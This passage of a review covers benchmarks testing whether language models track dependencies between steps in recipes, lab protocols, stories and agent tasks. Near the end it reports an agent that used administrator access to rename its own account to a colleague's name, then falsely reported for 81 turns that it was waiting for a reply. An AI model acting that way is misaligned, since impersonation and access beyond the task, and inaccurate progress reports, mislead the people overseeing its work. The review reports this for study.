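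OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.80. It still did slightly better on dependent pairs (F1 of 0.83) than on independent ones (0.76). Reasoning models have improved greatly since 2024, so these scores record where the bias appeared but don't measure current models.

One of Lal and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the shortcut they suspect, relying on the order of the steps, is only part of the explanation. They swapped the two steps in each independent pair within the recipe and asked the question again with the same step numbers. A model that assumed later steps always depend on earlier ones would answer "yes" both times. Llama 3 8B came close to this, giving the same answer in 84% of cases. GPT-4o gave the same answer in only 48%. It had answered "yes" to 81% of the original questions, so it answered "yes" to at most 67% of the swapped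 ones. Its answers must therefore have depended on the content of the steps as well as their position. Perhaps it treated a familiar order as a necessary one, which would make it less likely to answer "yes" when the swap made the order unusual.

Some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. A published example labels "beat cream until it begins to thicken" and "add sugar; beat until stiff peaks form" as independent because the sugar is said to go into the dough. But whipped cream forms stiff peaks and dough doesn't, so the sugar almost certainly goes into the cream. In the swapped recipe, where the cream comes first, a model that correctly labels the steps as dependent is marked wrong. Mistakes like this would have to be very common to explain a score of 19%.

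GPT-4o also gave contradictory answers to the *before* and *after* versions of a question in 20% of cases when it answered directly, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 54%.

Models sometimes missed real dependencies too, especially ones that run through several steps. Lal and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers that GPT-4o had explained. In 40% of them, the model missed that two steps were connected through a third. For example, it wrote that cooling the shortcakes does not depend on preparing the flour mixture, because the cooling involves shortcakes that are already baked. Another 20% overlooked what an earlier step produces, and 18% overlooked a precondition of the later step. Missed dependencies are probably overrepresented in this sample, because the scores in the table imply that about three quarters of GPT-4o's errors with this prompt were independent pairs that it called dependent.

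### Steps that can happen at the same time

Recognising which steps are independent saves time because they can overlap. If melting the butter takes four minutes, whisking takes two and frying takes three, the omelette takes nine minutes one step at a time, but seven if the cook whisks while the butter melts. In general, the shortest possible time is the length of the longest path through the graph. But a planner also has to keep track of shared equipment, because two dishes that need the oven at different temperatures can go in either order but not at once.

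Pallagani and colleagues included questions about simultaneous steps in FABLE, which borrows eight kinds of question from *data-flow analysis*. Software engineers use this technique to work out where a program's values come from and where they go. The benchmark has 100 questions of each kind for recipes, for travel routes and for plans that a computer generated for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers tested three models with about 8 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason did best:

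| Kind of question | Example from a recipe | Only possible answer in recipes | DeepSeek-R1 8B, recipes | DeepSeek-R1 8B, puzzle plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching definitions | Does step 3 use the oven from step 1? | yes | 81% | 92% |
| Available expressions | Is the oven from step 1 still available in step 2? | yes | 75% | 87% |
| Very busy expressions | Do several later steps use the saucepan from step 1? | | 80% | 97% |
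| Live variables | Are the eggs still needed after step 3? | | 93% | 97% |
| Type-state | If we skip step 2, can we still use the sugar in step 3? | no | 86% | 94% |
| Taint | Does using eggs in step 2 raise a safety concern? | yes | 80% | 100% |
| Concurrency | Can we preheat and bake at the same time? | no | 80% | 63% |
| Intervals | What is the last time interval in step 1? | | 96% | 31% |

The third column shows that for five of the eight kinds, every recipe question has the same correct answer, so a program that always gave that answer would score 100%. Pallagani and colleagues attribute this to recipes themselves, in which ingredients stay available and actions mostly follow one another. But in one of their own sample recipes, the cook heats oil "while the eggs are cooking", and such overlaps are common in recipes. Because the correct answer to every concurrency question about recipes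 is "no", a model that scores 80% on them has simply said "no" 80% of the time, which doesn't show whether it can find steps that overlap.

The puzzle plans are a better test of concurrency. DeepSeek-R1 8B got 63% right, a code model called Granite got 62% and Llama 3.1 8B got 52%, where guessing would give 50%. One example question is whether a ferry can unload one car and load another at the same time. The ferry in this standard puzzle carries one car at a time, but the published prompt doesn't include that rule, so a model has to know the puzzle already. The 100% for taint is less impressive than it looks, because these questions are about whether a step spoils what the next step needs, which no step can do in a plan that works.

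The interval questions about puzzle plans come closest to testing dependencies directly, because the model has to say which other steps determine when a given step can happen. DeepSeek-R1 8B got 31% right, Granite 16% and Llama 8%. All three are small models, and even the best ran in compressed form.

Larger systems, too, seem to struggle with more elaborate plans. WorfBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares the workflows that models write for agents with reference workflows. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did much worse when the reference was a graph than when it was a single line of steps.

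### Putting shuffled steps back in order

Rahmani and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of procedures. They collected articles from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and used GPT-4.1 to remove those that were only collections of advice, cut unnecessary steps and correct the order where needed. This left 6,885 procedures with a median of four steps, on subjects from computers to pets. They made five tasks from each procedure and also had the models write a complete plan from the goal alone:

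| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 75.7% | 78.8% | 65.4% | 21.6% |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 73.6% | 78.2% | 43.6% | 26.3% |
| Find a step that belongs to another procedure | 66.5% | 71.1% | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 63.0% | 58.7% | 49.6% | 16.0% |
| Write the next step | 79.7% | 77.0% | 73.3% | 50.4% |
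| Write a whole plan | 92.1% | 84.5% | 75.7% | 53.6% |

Gemini and Qwen reasoned before answering, but GPT-5.6 Sol had its reasoning switched off, so its scores understate its ability. Reasoning may not help much with ordering, though. It raised Qwen3 32B's ordering score only from 48.6% to 49.6%, but raised its score for choosing a missing step by 13 percentage points. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

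GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest ordering score of 12 models, at 63.0%. It restored the reference order in 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Random guessing would be right half the time with two steps and about once in 360,000 attempts with nine. Even when the model did not restore the exact order, much of it was usually close. Its score on a measure of partial agreement, where 100 means identical, fell only from 86.8 for two steps to 76.6 for nine or more.

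Some of the failures had nothing to do with ordering. When Gemini 3 Flash always chose the likeliest next token, the scoring program couldn't read 440 of its answers. With some randomness, that number fell to 57, and the model's ordering score rose slightly to 59.4%.

Gemini 3 Flash found the foreign step more often in longer procedures, in 80.3% of those with nine or more steps compared with 68.5% of those with four, probably because more context makes the step easier to spot. Qwen3 4B did worse on longer procedures, falling from 51.1% at three steps to 42.5% at seven or eight.

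### When several orders are valid

The ordering task counts only the reference order as correct. In the omelette recipe, the cook may whisk first or melt first, so a model that respected every dependency and otherwise chose at random would match the reference half the time. With two such free choices, it would match a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.1% on long procedures lies between these figures, so a model that never broke a dependency could in principle get the same score.

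A real model is more likely to match the reference order than one choosing at random, because it has learned the order people normally use. The wikiHow procedures may also have fewer free choices than recipes, since they come from articles selected for having steps in an ordered sequence. The reference orders are not always right either. People checked 200 of the edited procedures, and a majority judged 81.5% correct. For these reasons, 63.0% is closer to a lower limit than an estimate of how often the model finds a workable order.

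GPT-5.6 Sol's own plans also suggest that it doesn't often put steps in an unworkable order. The judge found no critical failure in 92.1% of them, meaning nothing serious enough to stop someone from reaching the goal. A plan for turning ordinary flour into cake flour failed because it left out the cornstarch, but a plan for checking how long a Linux computer has been running passed even though its command printed the answer in another format. The judge was also supposed to accept a different order if the result was the same, but frequent unworkable orders should have caused more failures.

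However, a model could write good plans and still be poor at sorting someone else's shuffled steps, because writing a plan gives it two advantages that sorting doesn't. It writes the steps in sequence, much as the articles it learned from do, and it chooses the steps itself, so it can avoid a method whose order it doesn't know.

The figure of 92.1% is uncertain too. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that Rahmani and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts. On 200 plans that people had also checked, it accepted 84.8% of the sound ones and rejected 80.2% of the faulty ones. At those rates, it would accept only about 85% of plans even if all were sound. It accepted a larger share of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, so its error rates must be different for them, and the published check can't be used to correct the figure.

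Rahmani and colleagues also found that models with higher ordering scores wrote more valid plans, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 14 model configurations. But scores for choosing the last step and finding a foreign step correlated with plan validity almost as strongly (0.95 and 0.93), so the correlations may reflect general ability more than ordering in particular. Two versions of Qwen3 4B had similar ordering scores but differed widely in planning. The one that restored 38.0% of the orders wrote valid plans 11.2% of the time, while the one that restored 35.2% did so 57.3% of the time.

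A fairer test would represent each procedure as a graph of which steps depend on which, then count how many of those dependencies a model's order violates. Both orders of the omelette recipe would get full marks, while an order that put serving before plating would lose some. Rahmani and colleagues note that neither of their ordering scores shows which dependency a model broke.

### Procedures published in 2026

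To check whether models had seen the wikiHow articles during training, Rahmani and colleagues made a second set from 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, after the release of every model they tested except possibly GPT-5.6 Sol. They then compared scores on the two sets, adjusting for subject and length.

Average scores for choosing the last step, choosing a missing step and finding a foreign step changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Average scores fell by 8.3 points for ordering steps, 7.5 for writing the next step and 16.2 for writing a whole plan. All 14 configurations did worse on these three tasks. Gemini 3 Flash's ordering score fell by about 20 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 12. The paper's summary that scores "remain stable" therefore applies only to the tasks where models pick out a step.

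Memory of the old articles could explain this pattern. When several orders are valid, a model that remembers the article can reproduce its order, while one that doesn't can only pick a sensible one. But the new set also comes from a modified selection process, and its goals are shorter, averaging 7.1 words instead of 10.6. A shorter goal leaves more room for a plan that uses a different method from the reference, which the judge may then reject. Matching the two sets by goal length instead of procedure length gave an even larger gap for whole plans, 19.7 points, but few of the older procedures had goals that short.

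### Missing prerequisites in lab protocols

A broken dependency in a laboratory protocol may go unnoticed for days, until the experiment fails. Several recent benchmarks therefore test whether models can find such faults before anyone runs the protocol.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LABCOMPILER*, started from sound biology protocols and introduced one error into each. Some errors removed a step that a later one relies on, such as stopping a labelling reaction before washing the cells. Others made two distant steps clash, for example by preparing one number of samples and later using reagents for another. The models had to name the type of error and repair the protocol. Two AI judges compared each repair with the original and gave full, half or no credit. These are the results on 2,000 protocols, with the share of errors that each system named correctly and then its repair score out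 of 100:

| Error | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 79.6%, 39.0 | 78.4%, 38.9 | 93.8%, 44.4 |
| Clash between distant steps | 48.4%, 55.3 | 54.4%, 56.2 | 66.8%, 72.4 |
| Wrong setting or reagent | 72.6%, 52.6 | 79.4%, 61.2 | 85.6%, 63.9 |
| Vague instruction | 48.2%, 26.8 | 47.4%, 25.3 | 64.2%, 35.3 |

Models detected missing steps far more reliably than they restored them. The rest of the protocol can reveal a gap, because a later step depends on something that hasn't been done, but it usually doesn't show exactly what the missing step was, including which chemical was used and for how long. The opposite was true of clashes between steps, where both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had repair scores above the share of clashes they labelled correctly. The text still contains the information needed to repair a clash, and a model can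 make the two steps agree without choosing the right label.

Li and colleagues' system runs DeepSeek V4 Pro in a loop that diagnoses, repairs and checks a protocol, using notes from 400 earlier examples of the same kinds of error. It improved every score, but its repair score for missing steps was only 44.4. Its advantage over DeepSeek alone was larger on 259 protocols with natural mistakes, written by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. With its notes, the system named 76.8% of these errors, compared with 43.6% for DeepSeek alone, and raised the repair score from 39.5 to 55.5.

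Every protocol in that test of 2,000 contained an error, so it can't show how often a model objects to a sound one. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, tested this as well. About half of their 2,649 short protocols, which have up to seven steps, were sound, and the models had to mark any faulty steps:

| Model | Faulty steps found | Marked steps that were faulty | Sound protocols rejected |
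|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 56.6% | 41.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6% | 35.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 50.6% | 67.2% | 9.5% |
| Shao and colleagues' trained checker | 70.3% | 85.0% | 9.4% |

GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected nearly as many sound protocols as random guessing would. The bias towards seeing dependence could contribute, because a model that wrongly treats one step as needing another will reject a protocol that omits the other. A general tendency to find fault when asked to look for errors would have the same effect.

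The trained checker is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that learned from about 22,000 protocols. Shao and colleagues built the training and test errors in the same way, mostly with the help of language models, and this similarity gives the checker an advantage over models that had never seen such examples. But it found only 49% of the steps whose prerequisites were missing or no longer held, its lowest score for any type of error. It did much better on steps with the wrong action (F1 of 0.85, against 0.60 for prerequisites), perhaps because finding an unmet prerequisite requires comparing a step with earlier ones, while a wrong action can look out of place on its own. Prerequisite errors also made up only 9% of the faulty steps in the training data, so the small number of examples may be part of the reason.

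*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) gives models more help by including how an experiment failed. Biologists introduced an error, such as a changed incubation temperature, into each of 125 protocol tasks and described the bad result it would cause. The model has to work backwards from that result to the error. In the older version, models chose from a list of answers. The new tasks also use longer protocols, some as PDF files. Across the types of task that the two versions share, accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new one. The drop reflects the harder format as well as the content, and it covers other skills besides troubleshooting, such as searching the literature.

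Models are better at writing down a protocol's dependencies than at noticing a broken one. Li and colleagues' system converts each protocol into a graph of operations before it assigns work to machines. AI judges gave these graphs 94.6 out of 100 for keeping the relations between operations and 96.4 for including the right operations. Rewording a protocol or converting its units barely changed the graph. Writing out the graph first might therefore help find faults, because a program can check whether each operation has the inputs it needs.

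### Changing a step without breaking later ones

Scientists often adapt a published protocol to their own experiment. Doubling the size of a sample, for instance, may also require more reagent, a larger tube and a longer mixing time several steps later. To make such a change safely, a model has to identify the later steps that depend on the edited one.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal et al., 2026) builds 149 tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols on Benchling, a platform for laboratory work. Each task pairs a question a scientist might ask a model with a weighted list of points that a good answer should cover, including effects on later steps. At least two biologists with doctorates reviewed each task.

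On average, Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the points on the list, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 47.1%, and seven other models earned between 34.1% and 45.7%. All nine could search the web and used their highest reasoning settings. These percentages don't measure how many of the resulting protocols would work. An answer may have scored low because it left out a useful check, not because it would have ruined the experiment.

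The models' answers to the same question also varied between attempts. When only the best of ten attempts at each task counted, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.5%. A scientist would have to recognise the best answer to benefit from this, and even then Claude would still miss about a quarter of the credit.

GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested, graded the answers. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, it gave every model higher marks, by 5.7 points on average and by 10.6 points for its own answers. Claude came first with either grader. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks and did not test human experts on them, so the scores don't measure how far models are from a competent scientist.

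Only 14 of the 149 tasks are mainly about writing an adapted procedure. More are about reviewing a plan (38), interpreting a result (35) or finding the cause of a failure (29). The overall score therefore measures judgment about protocols in general, and it gives less evidence than the benchmark's size suggests about whether models can edit one step and then update every later step it affects.

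## Following causal chains through a story

Later steps in a protocol need the results of earlier ones. In a story, events often form a *causal chain*, in which each event causes the next. For example, heavy rain floods a road, the flood closes the road, and the closure makes someone miss a flight. A reader who follows the chain knows that the rain led to the missed flight, even if no sentence connects the two.

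Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested whether models can follow causal chains through a story. A language model invented events, and the researchers picked some at random to form a chain. The model then wrote a sentence for each link, which had to show that the second event would not have happened without the first. This produced about 2,500 stories. As a check, researchers who had not seen the chains tried to rebuild them from 100 of the stories and succeeded 98% of the time. The models under test read each story and judged, for ten pairs of events, whether one had caused the other, directly or indirectly. The researchers mainly tested GPT-4o and repeated the tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024.

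### Telling the story backwards

A writer can present the same causal chain forward or in reverse. In one example, the forward version has an art exhibition lead to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The reverse version starts with the fundraiser, attributes it to the successful tasting, and then attributes the tasting to the exhibition. Both versions make every link explicit with phrases such as "because of".

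GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on reverse ones, where it often took the event mentioned earlier to be the cause. Asking it for written reasoning or giving it three worked examples made little difference, even though one example was a reverse story and another contradicted common knowledge.

Models also make mistakes about time because of order of mention, but in these stories the causal links are explicit. A model that always picks the earlier-mentioned event as the cause will be right on every forward story, so high accuracy on those stories is weak evidence that a model has followed the chain.

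Other studies found similar effects. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) tested six older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Some did significantly worse when a text put the effect before the cause, especially when the text only implied the causal link. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) found that models sometimes changed their answers when a question switched from "Does X cause Y?" to "Is Y caused by X?".

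### When the story contradicts what the model knows

For a second test, Yamin and colleagues wrote stories that conflict with prior knowledge. In one, a woman loses sleep because of a stressful job, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and the cheerfulness improves her thinking. The job therefore leads to her happiness in this story, but a model that relies on how jobs usually affect people answers "no" when asked whether it did.

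GPT-4o did well when a story agreed with its prior knowledge and poorly when it did not. The researchers then repeated the test with chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims taken from web pages. They found conflicts by asking the model whether each effect would be unusual, as it would be for streambank erosion leading to higher prices. GPT-4o wrote one set of stories about these chains, and the other set consists of the original web sentences. All of them run forwards, so that order could not add to the difficulty. These are GPT-4o's scores:

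| Stories | Agrees with prior knowledge? | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Answer read from an extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | yes | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by GPT-4o | no | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences | yes | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences | no | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Written reasoning recovered only about 6 points of the loss. For Llama 3.1 8B, it made almost no difference on the conflicting web stories and lowered accuracy on the conflicting stories that GPT-4o wrote.

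Some of the errors on the web stories may be reasonable, because a cause of a cause is not always a cause. *Com²* (2025), a benchmark of everyday reasoning, distinguishes two ways a chain can break. In *scene drift*, the links belong to different situations. In a *threshold effect*, the first event affects the second too weakly for the second to bring about the third. One of the web stories shows scene drift in a chain that runs from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger. The rejection that follows bad credit is a refused loan, but the one that causes anger is part of a description of a bully. The answer key still counts bankruptcy as a cause of the anger. Pairs like this are probably more common among the conflicts, because joining unrelated situations produces unusual effects. The stories that GPT-4o wrote have less of this problem, so 67.2% is the better measure of the shortcut.

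### Longer chains and branching ones

Accuracy fell as chains grew, but mainly in stories that ran backwards or conflicted with prior knowledge. This is probably because a shortcut is equally easy at any length, while following the chain gets harder with every link. Two randomly chosen events are 1.7 links apart on average in a chain of four events, and 4.3 links apart in a chain of twelve. The added difficulty shows only when the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because the model then has to join all the links correctly to get the right one.

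Models also score lower on questions with more steps in tests on other subjects, but these tests can't isolate the effect of the number of steps. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), GPT-4o's score fell from 53 out of 100 on two-step questions to 37 on four-step ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of exact answers fell from 45% to 41%. However, each extra step also added another misleading chain of evidence to the prompt. *NovelHopQA* (2025) reports that accuracy on questions about novels fell both with more steps and with longer passages, of up to 128,000 tokens.

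The way a text describes a distant cause can also make models less likely to choose it. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025), short stories ended with a surprising event that had two possible causes. Both people and models chose the earlier cause more often when the verb presented it as ongoing ("was leaking") than when it was presented as complete ("leaked"). When it was presented as complete, models chose it much less often than people did.

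Real stories also branch. Yamin and colleagues included *forks*, in which one event has several effects, and *colliders*, in which several events share an effect. In their example, heavy rain causes both a power outage and flooded streets, and these together cause a traffic jam:

```
                 +--> power outage ----+
heavy rainfall --+                     +--> traffic jam
                 +--> flooded streets -+
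```

The outage comes before the flooding in the text but doesn't cause it, so a reader can't answer every question just by putting the events in order. GPT-4o did somewhat worse on branching stories than on simple chains, but reversal and conflict each lowered its performance much more.

### Extracting the chain first

The last column of the table comes from a different procedure, in which the model received a story and a shuffled list of its events and had to arrange the events in a single causal chain. The researchers then read the answers off this chain without querying the model again, counting every event as a cause of all the events after it.

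This recovered most of the lost accuracy. On the randomly generated chains, the model was as accurate on reverse stories as on forward ones, and almost as accurate on conflicting stories as on ordinary ones. Evidently it could find the right order in the text, but when it answered questions about reverse stories directly, its answers often disagreed with the chain it had extracted.

The gain vanished for reverse stories when the model had to answer from both the story and its own chain. Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the whole chain forces a model to work through the story, and that seeing the story again lets it fall back on the shortcut. But the two procedures also differ in another way, because when only the chain is used, no model judges whether a stressful job can cause happiness. Having the model answer from the chain without the story would show whether the story itself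 is the distraction.

The chain format also helps because a model that has to put all the events in one line can't treat two of them as unrelated. It still has to get their order right, and guessing would do that only half the time, so a score of 98.7% shows that the model uses the text. But extraction did not significantly improve accuracy on the CauseNet stories where the true structure includes forks and colliders.

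Extraction is also much harder when the text is long and leaves causes unstated. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) removed the causal diagrams from 292 academic papers and asked models to rebuild them from the text, which averages about 40,000 characters per paper. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.535, ahead of GPT-5.2 (0.510) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.501). Scores on the papers that mentioned the fewest of the diagram's variables were about half those on the papers that mentioned the most.

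Giving Claude the names of all the variables raised its score only to 0.551, and Saklad and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning is the main difficulty. The answer key may also be part of the difficulty. The text supported 85 to 90% of the links that models proposed, but only 17 to 33% matched the papers' diagrams, which leave out many relationships that the text describes. About 12% of the variables in the diagrams don't appear in the text.

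Extracting events and causal links from a text can help with fiction too. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) does this for film scripts before a model answers questions about them. In one case, this helped the model trace a character's handling of a ring back to a tense meal. The model still made errors when several related events could each have been the exact trigger.

### Whether newer models take the same shortcuts

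None of these newer studies repeats the comparison of forward and reverse stories on current reasoning models, so the evidence about order is indirect. In Saklad and colleagues' test, models reversed fewer than 1.1% of the links they matched to the diagram. This is encouraging, but the models were extracting a graph, which also kept GPT-4o from using the order shortcut.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, asked models direct questions about 4,145 short passages. They kept only causes and effects that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen3 model all judged unconnected without seeing the passage, so that models could not answer from prior knowledge. When Gemini 3 Flash had to pick a cause given in the text, it chose a wrong option that swapped cause and effect in just over 1% of all cases. It more often chose a true detail from the passage that was unrelated to the effect. The study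 did not vary the order in which the passages described events, so a model could still be sensitive to that order. Sakhawat and colleagues found that when small 2026 models make mistakes about the order of events in time, they still tend to follow the order in which the text mentions them.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of prior knowledge more directly. It asks 1,200 questions about the introductions to 100 well-known Wikipedia articles, then replaces the names, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping the required reasoning the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, a small drop in accuracy but 1.8 times as many errors. Three models were also tested with only some of the details replaced, and they did worst when about half were invented and the rest were real. Only 2% of Claude's wrong answers to the reasoning questions reproduced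 the original fact, so the model was rarely just reciting what it remembered. More reasoning did not narrow the gap between the familiar and invented versions, which for gpt-oss-20b was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort.

Whether a model follows a text over its prior knowledge depends partly on the quality of the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies. In one from 2021, models gave the remembered answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in the passage. In one from 2024, models followed the text 96% of the time when it was fluent and supported the new answer. Yamin and colleagues' stories give only a sentence to each surprising link, which may be one reason GPT-4o often disregarded them. Models can also rely too much on a text. On questions that called for its own knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from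 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge.

Written reasoning also helps models less when they judge real policies whose effects are counter-intuitive. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general, but by only about 5 in counter-intuitive cases. In one such case, an experiment found that more parents came late after day-care centres began to fine them for late pickups. Models got this case right only 39% of the time, even though it is among the most cited results in behavioural economics.

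### What would have happened otherwise

A reader who understands a causal chain should also be able to work out what changes if one event does. *METER* asks three questions about each passage. In one example, a patient's heart muscle dies gradually during four hours in which a blocked artery goes untreated. The questions concern what caused the poor blood supply, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether there would have been less damage if they had found the blockage earlier. These are the scores without worked examples, where guessing gives 20%:

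| | Cause given in the text | Effect of a new action | Effect of a different past |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Even a small model can identify a cause stated in the text. The strongest models tested were far behind people on questions about what would have happened if an earlier event had been different. Worked examples in the prompt helped only slightly, bringing Gemini 3 Pro to 77.5% and GPT-5 to 74.0%. Half of Gemini 3 Flash's errors on these questions were claims that the passage didn't support. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

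Models can also be too cautious. In an example from *CausalT5k* (2026), Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps, and the model must judge the claim that the machine would not have beeped if Bob hadn't pressed the button. The benchmark counts this claim as valid, but GPT-5.2 answered that it depends, because a timer might have set off the beep. GPT-5.2 gave this kind of answer 92% of the time, which is a mistake when a story gives enough information to decide. Its caution is defensible here, though, because the text gives only the order of the two events, and order alone doesn't establish a cause.

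When the beginning of a story changes, a model writing the ending has to carry the change through. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) includes a story about a girl's happy school trip to Paris, with a new beginning in which the plane crashes and kills everyone on board, including her. After training on example endings, an Olmo model repeated the original ending, in which she goes shopping and sees the sights.

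### Finding plot holes

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models notice when a story contradicts itself. They took a fact from the first part of a published story and rewrote the later parts as if that fact were false. People checked that each rewritten story contained a contradiction. The set has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The stories average 731 words.

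Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 76% of the stories correctly, the same as a group of English students. The reasoning model o1 got about 70% at every level of reasoning effort. With more effort, o3-mini, OpenAI's other reasoning model, improved from 55% to 63% but got worse at identifying the sentences that contradicted each other. On a second set of stories averaging about 2,700 words, o1 scored highest, at 61%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%. The models often mistook bluffing characters or talking animals for errors, and sometimes lost count of which characters were alive. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

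Models can also break a causal chain when they shorten a story. In one original, a dragon's brothers wake it from a year-long sleep, and it chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the sleeping dragon chased the prince. Ahuja and colleagues' best detector flagged such breaks in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate for any model, and in 31% of the human-written originals. Because it flagged so many originals, the detector probably raised many false alarms, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

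### Reading causes and discovering them

Following a causal chain in a story is different from discovering what causes what in the world. A model can correctly report that streambank erosion raises prices in a story without showing that erosion does so in reality. *METER* calls its easiest questions "causal discovery", but the passage already contains the cause.

Discovering causes from data requires ruling out other explanations. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates, but national wealth could account for both. In another example from *CausalT5k*, GPT-4o acknowledged this explanation and still concluded that the evidence weakly supported a positive relationship. Prior knowledge, which misleads models about unusual stories, often helps with this kind of question. A model that knows how altitude affects temperature can name the cause from the words "altitude"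 and "temperature" alone.

*Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) removes that help by using events with no meaningful names. It infers the causal direction from the probabilities a model assigns to the sequences, rather than asking the model which sequence is the cause.

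## Agents that must keep track of their own work

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, taking actions with tools and reading the results. Unlike a model that reads a recipe, laboratory protocol or story, an agent has to produce the steps itself. It may search the web, edit files, change a database or send messages, and each action alters the situation for the next one.

### When the procedure is the model's own

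*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from a 2025 benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was, copy it and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two messages from the system showed what had gone wrong, but the agent acted on neither.

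Here the agent chose a bad step that no written procedure would have contained. The freedom to choose can also make a task easier. In *ToolMATH* (2026), a test of chained tool calls, GPT-4o mini and two smaller models did much worse as the chains grew longer. GPT-5 stayed near the top of the scale, but it often solved a problem directly instead of making a long series of calls, so its score doesn't show how well it would do if it had to make every call.

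Some of the state an agent must track lies outside the text. If an agent renames an account, the account stays renamed whatever the agent writes afterwards, so it has to keep its own record in line with the accounts, files and databases it has changed. This adds a source of error, but the agent can reread a file instead of relying on memory.

The record can also grow longer than a model can read at once. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. The *harness*, the software that runs the model's tools and decides what text it sees, then has to drop or summarise older material. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) therefore distinguish between the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once and what a system keeps between sessions. Summarising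 lets a model with a short context work through a long task, but it may lose a detail that matters later.

### Keeping a data analysis straight

In a real data analysis, definitions change as the work goes on. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 such analyses, built from notebooks on Kaggle, a data science website. Each is a series of about 33 requests, which the agent answers by writing and running Python code in a session that keeps its variables. On average, a request depends on information from about 11 turns earlier.

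One analysis looks for promising markets for Netflix over 36 turns. At turn 18, the user asks what would happen with a different cutoff for film length, but only for that question. At turn 24, the user wants the current top markets with their scores from turn 12, before a penalty for relying on too few directors. Three kinds of error could spoil that answer:

| Kind of error | What it would look like at turn 24 |
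|---|---|
| Forgetting | The agent fails to recall or use something from an earlier turn, such as how it calculated the scores |
| Selecting the wrong state | It uses the current scores, which include the penalty |
| Passing on an earlier error | It uses the scores from turn 12, but they were already wrong |

The five models Xu and colleagues tested all got fewer than half the requests right:

| Model | Average accuracy | Average actions per analysis |
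|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.6% | 170 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.7% | 115 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 133 |

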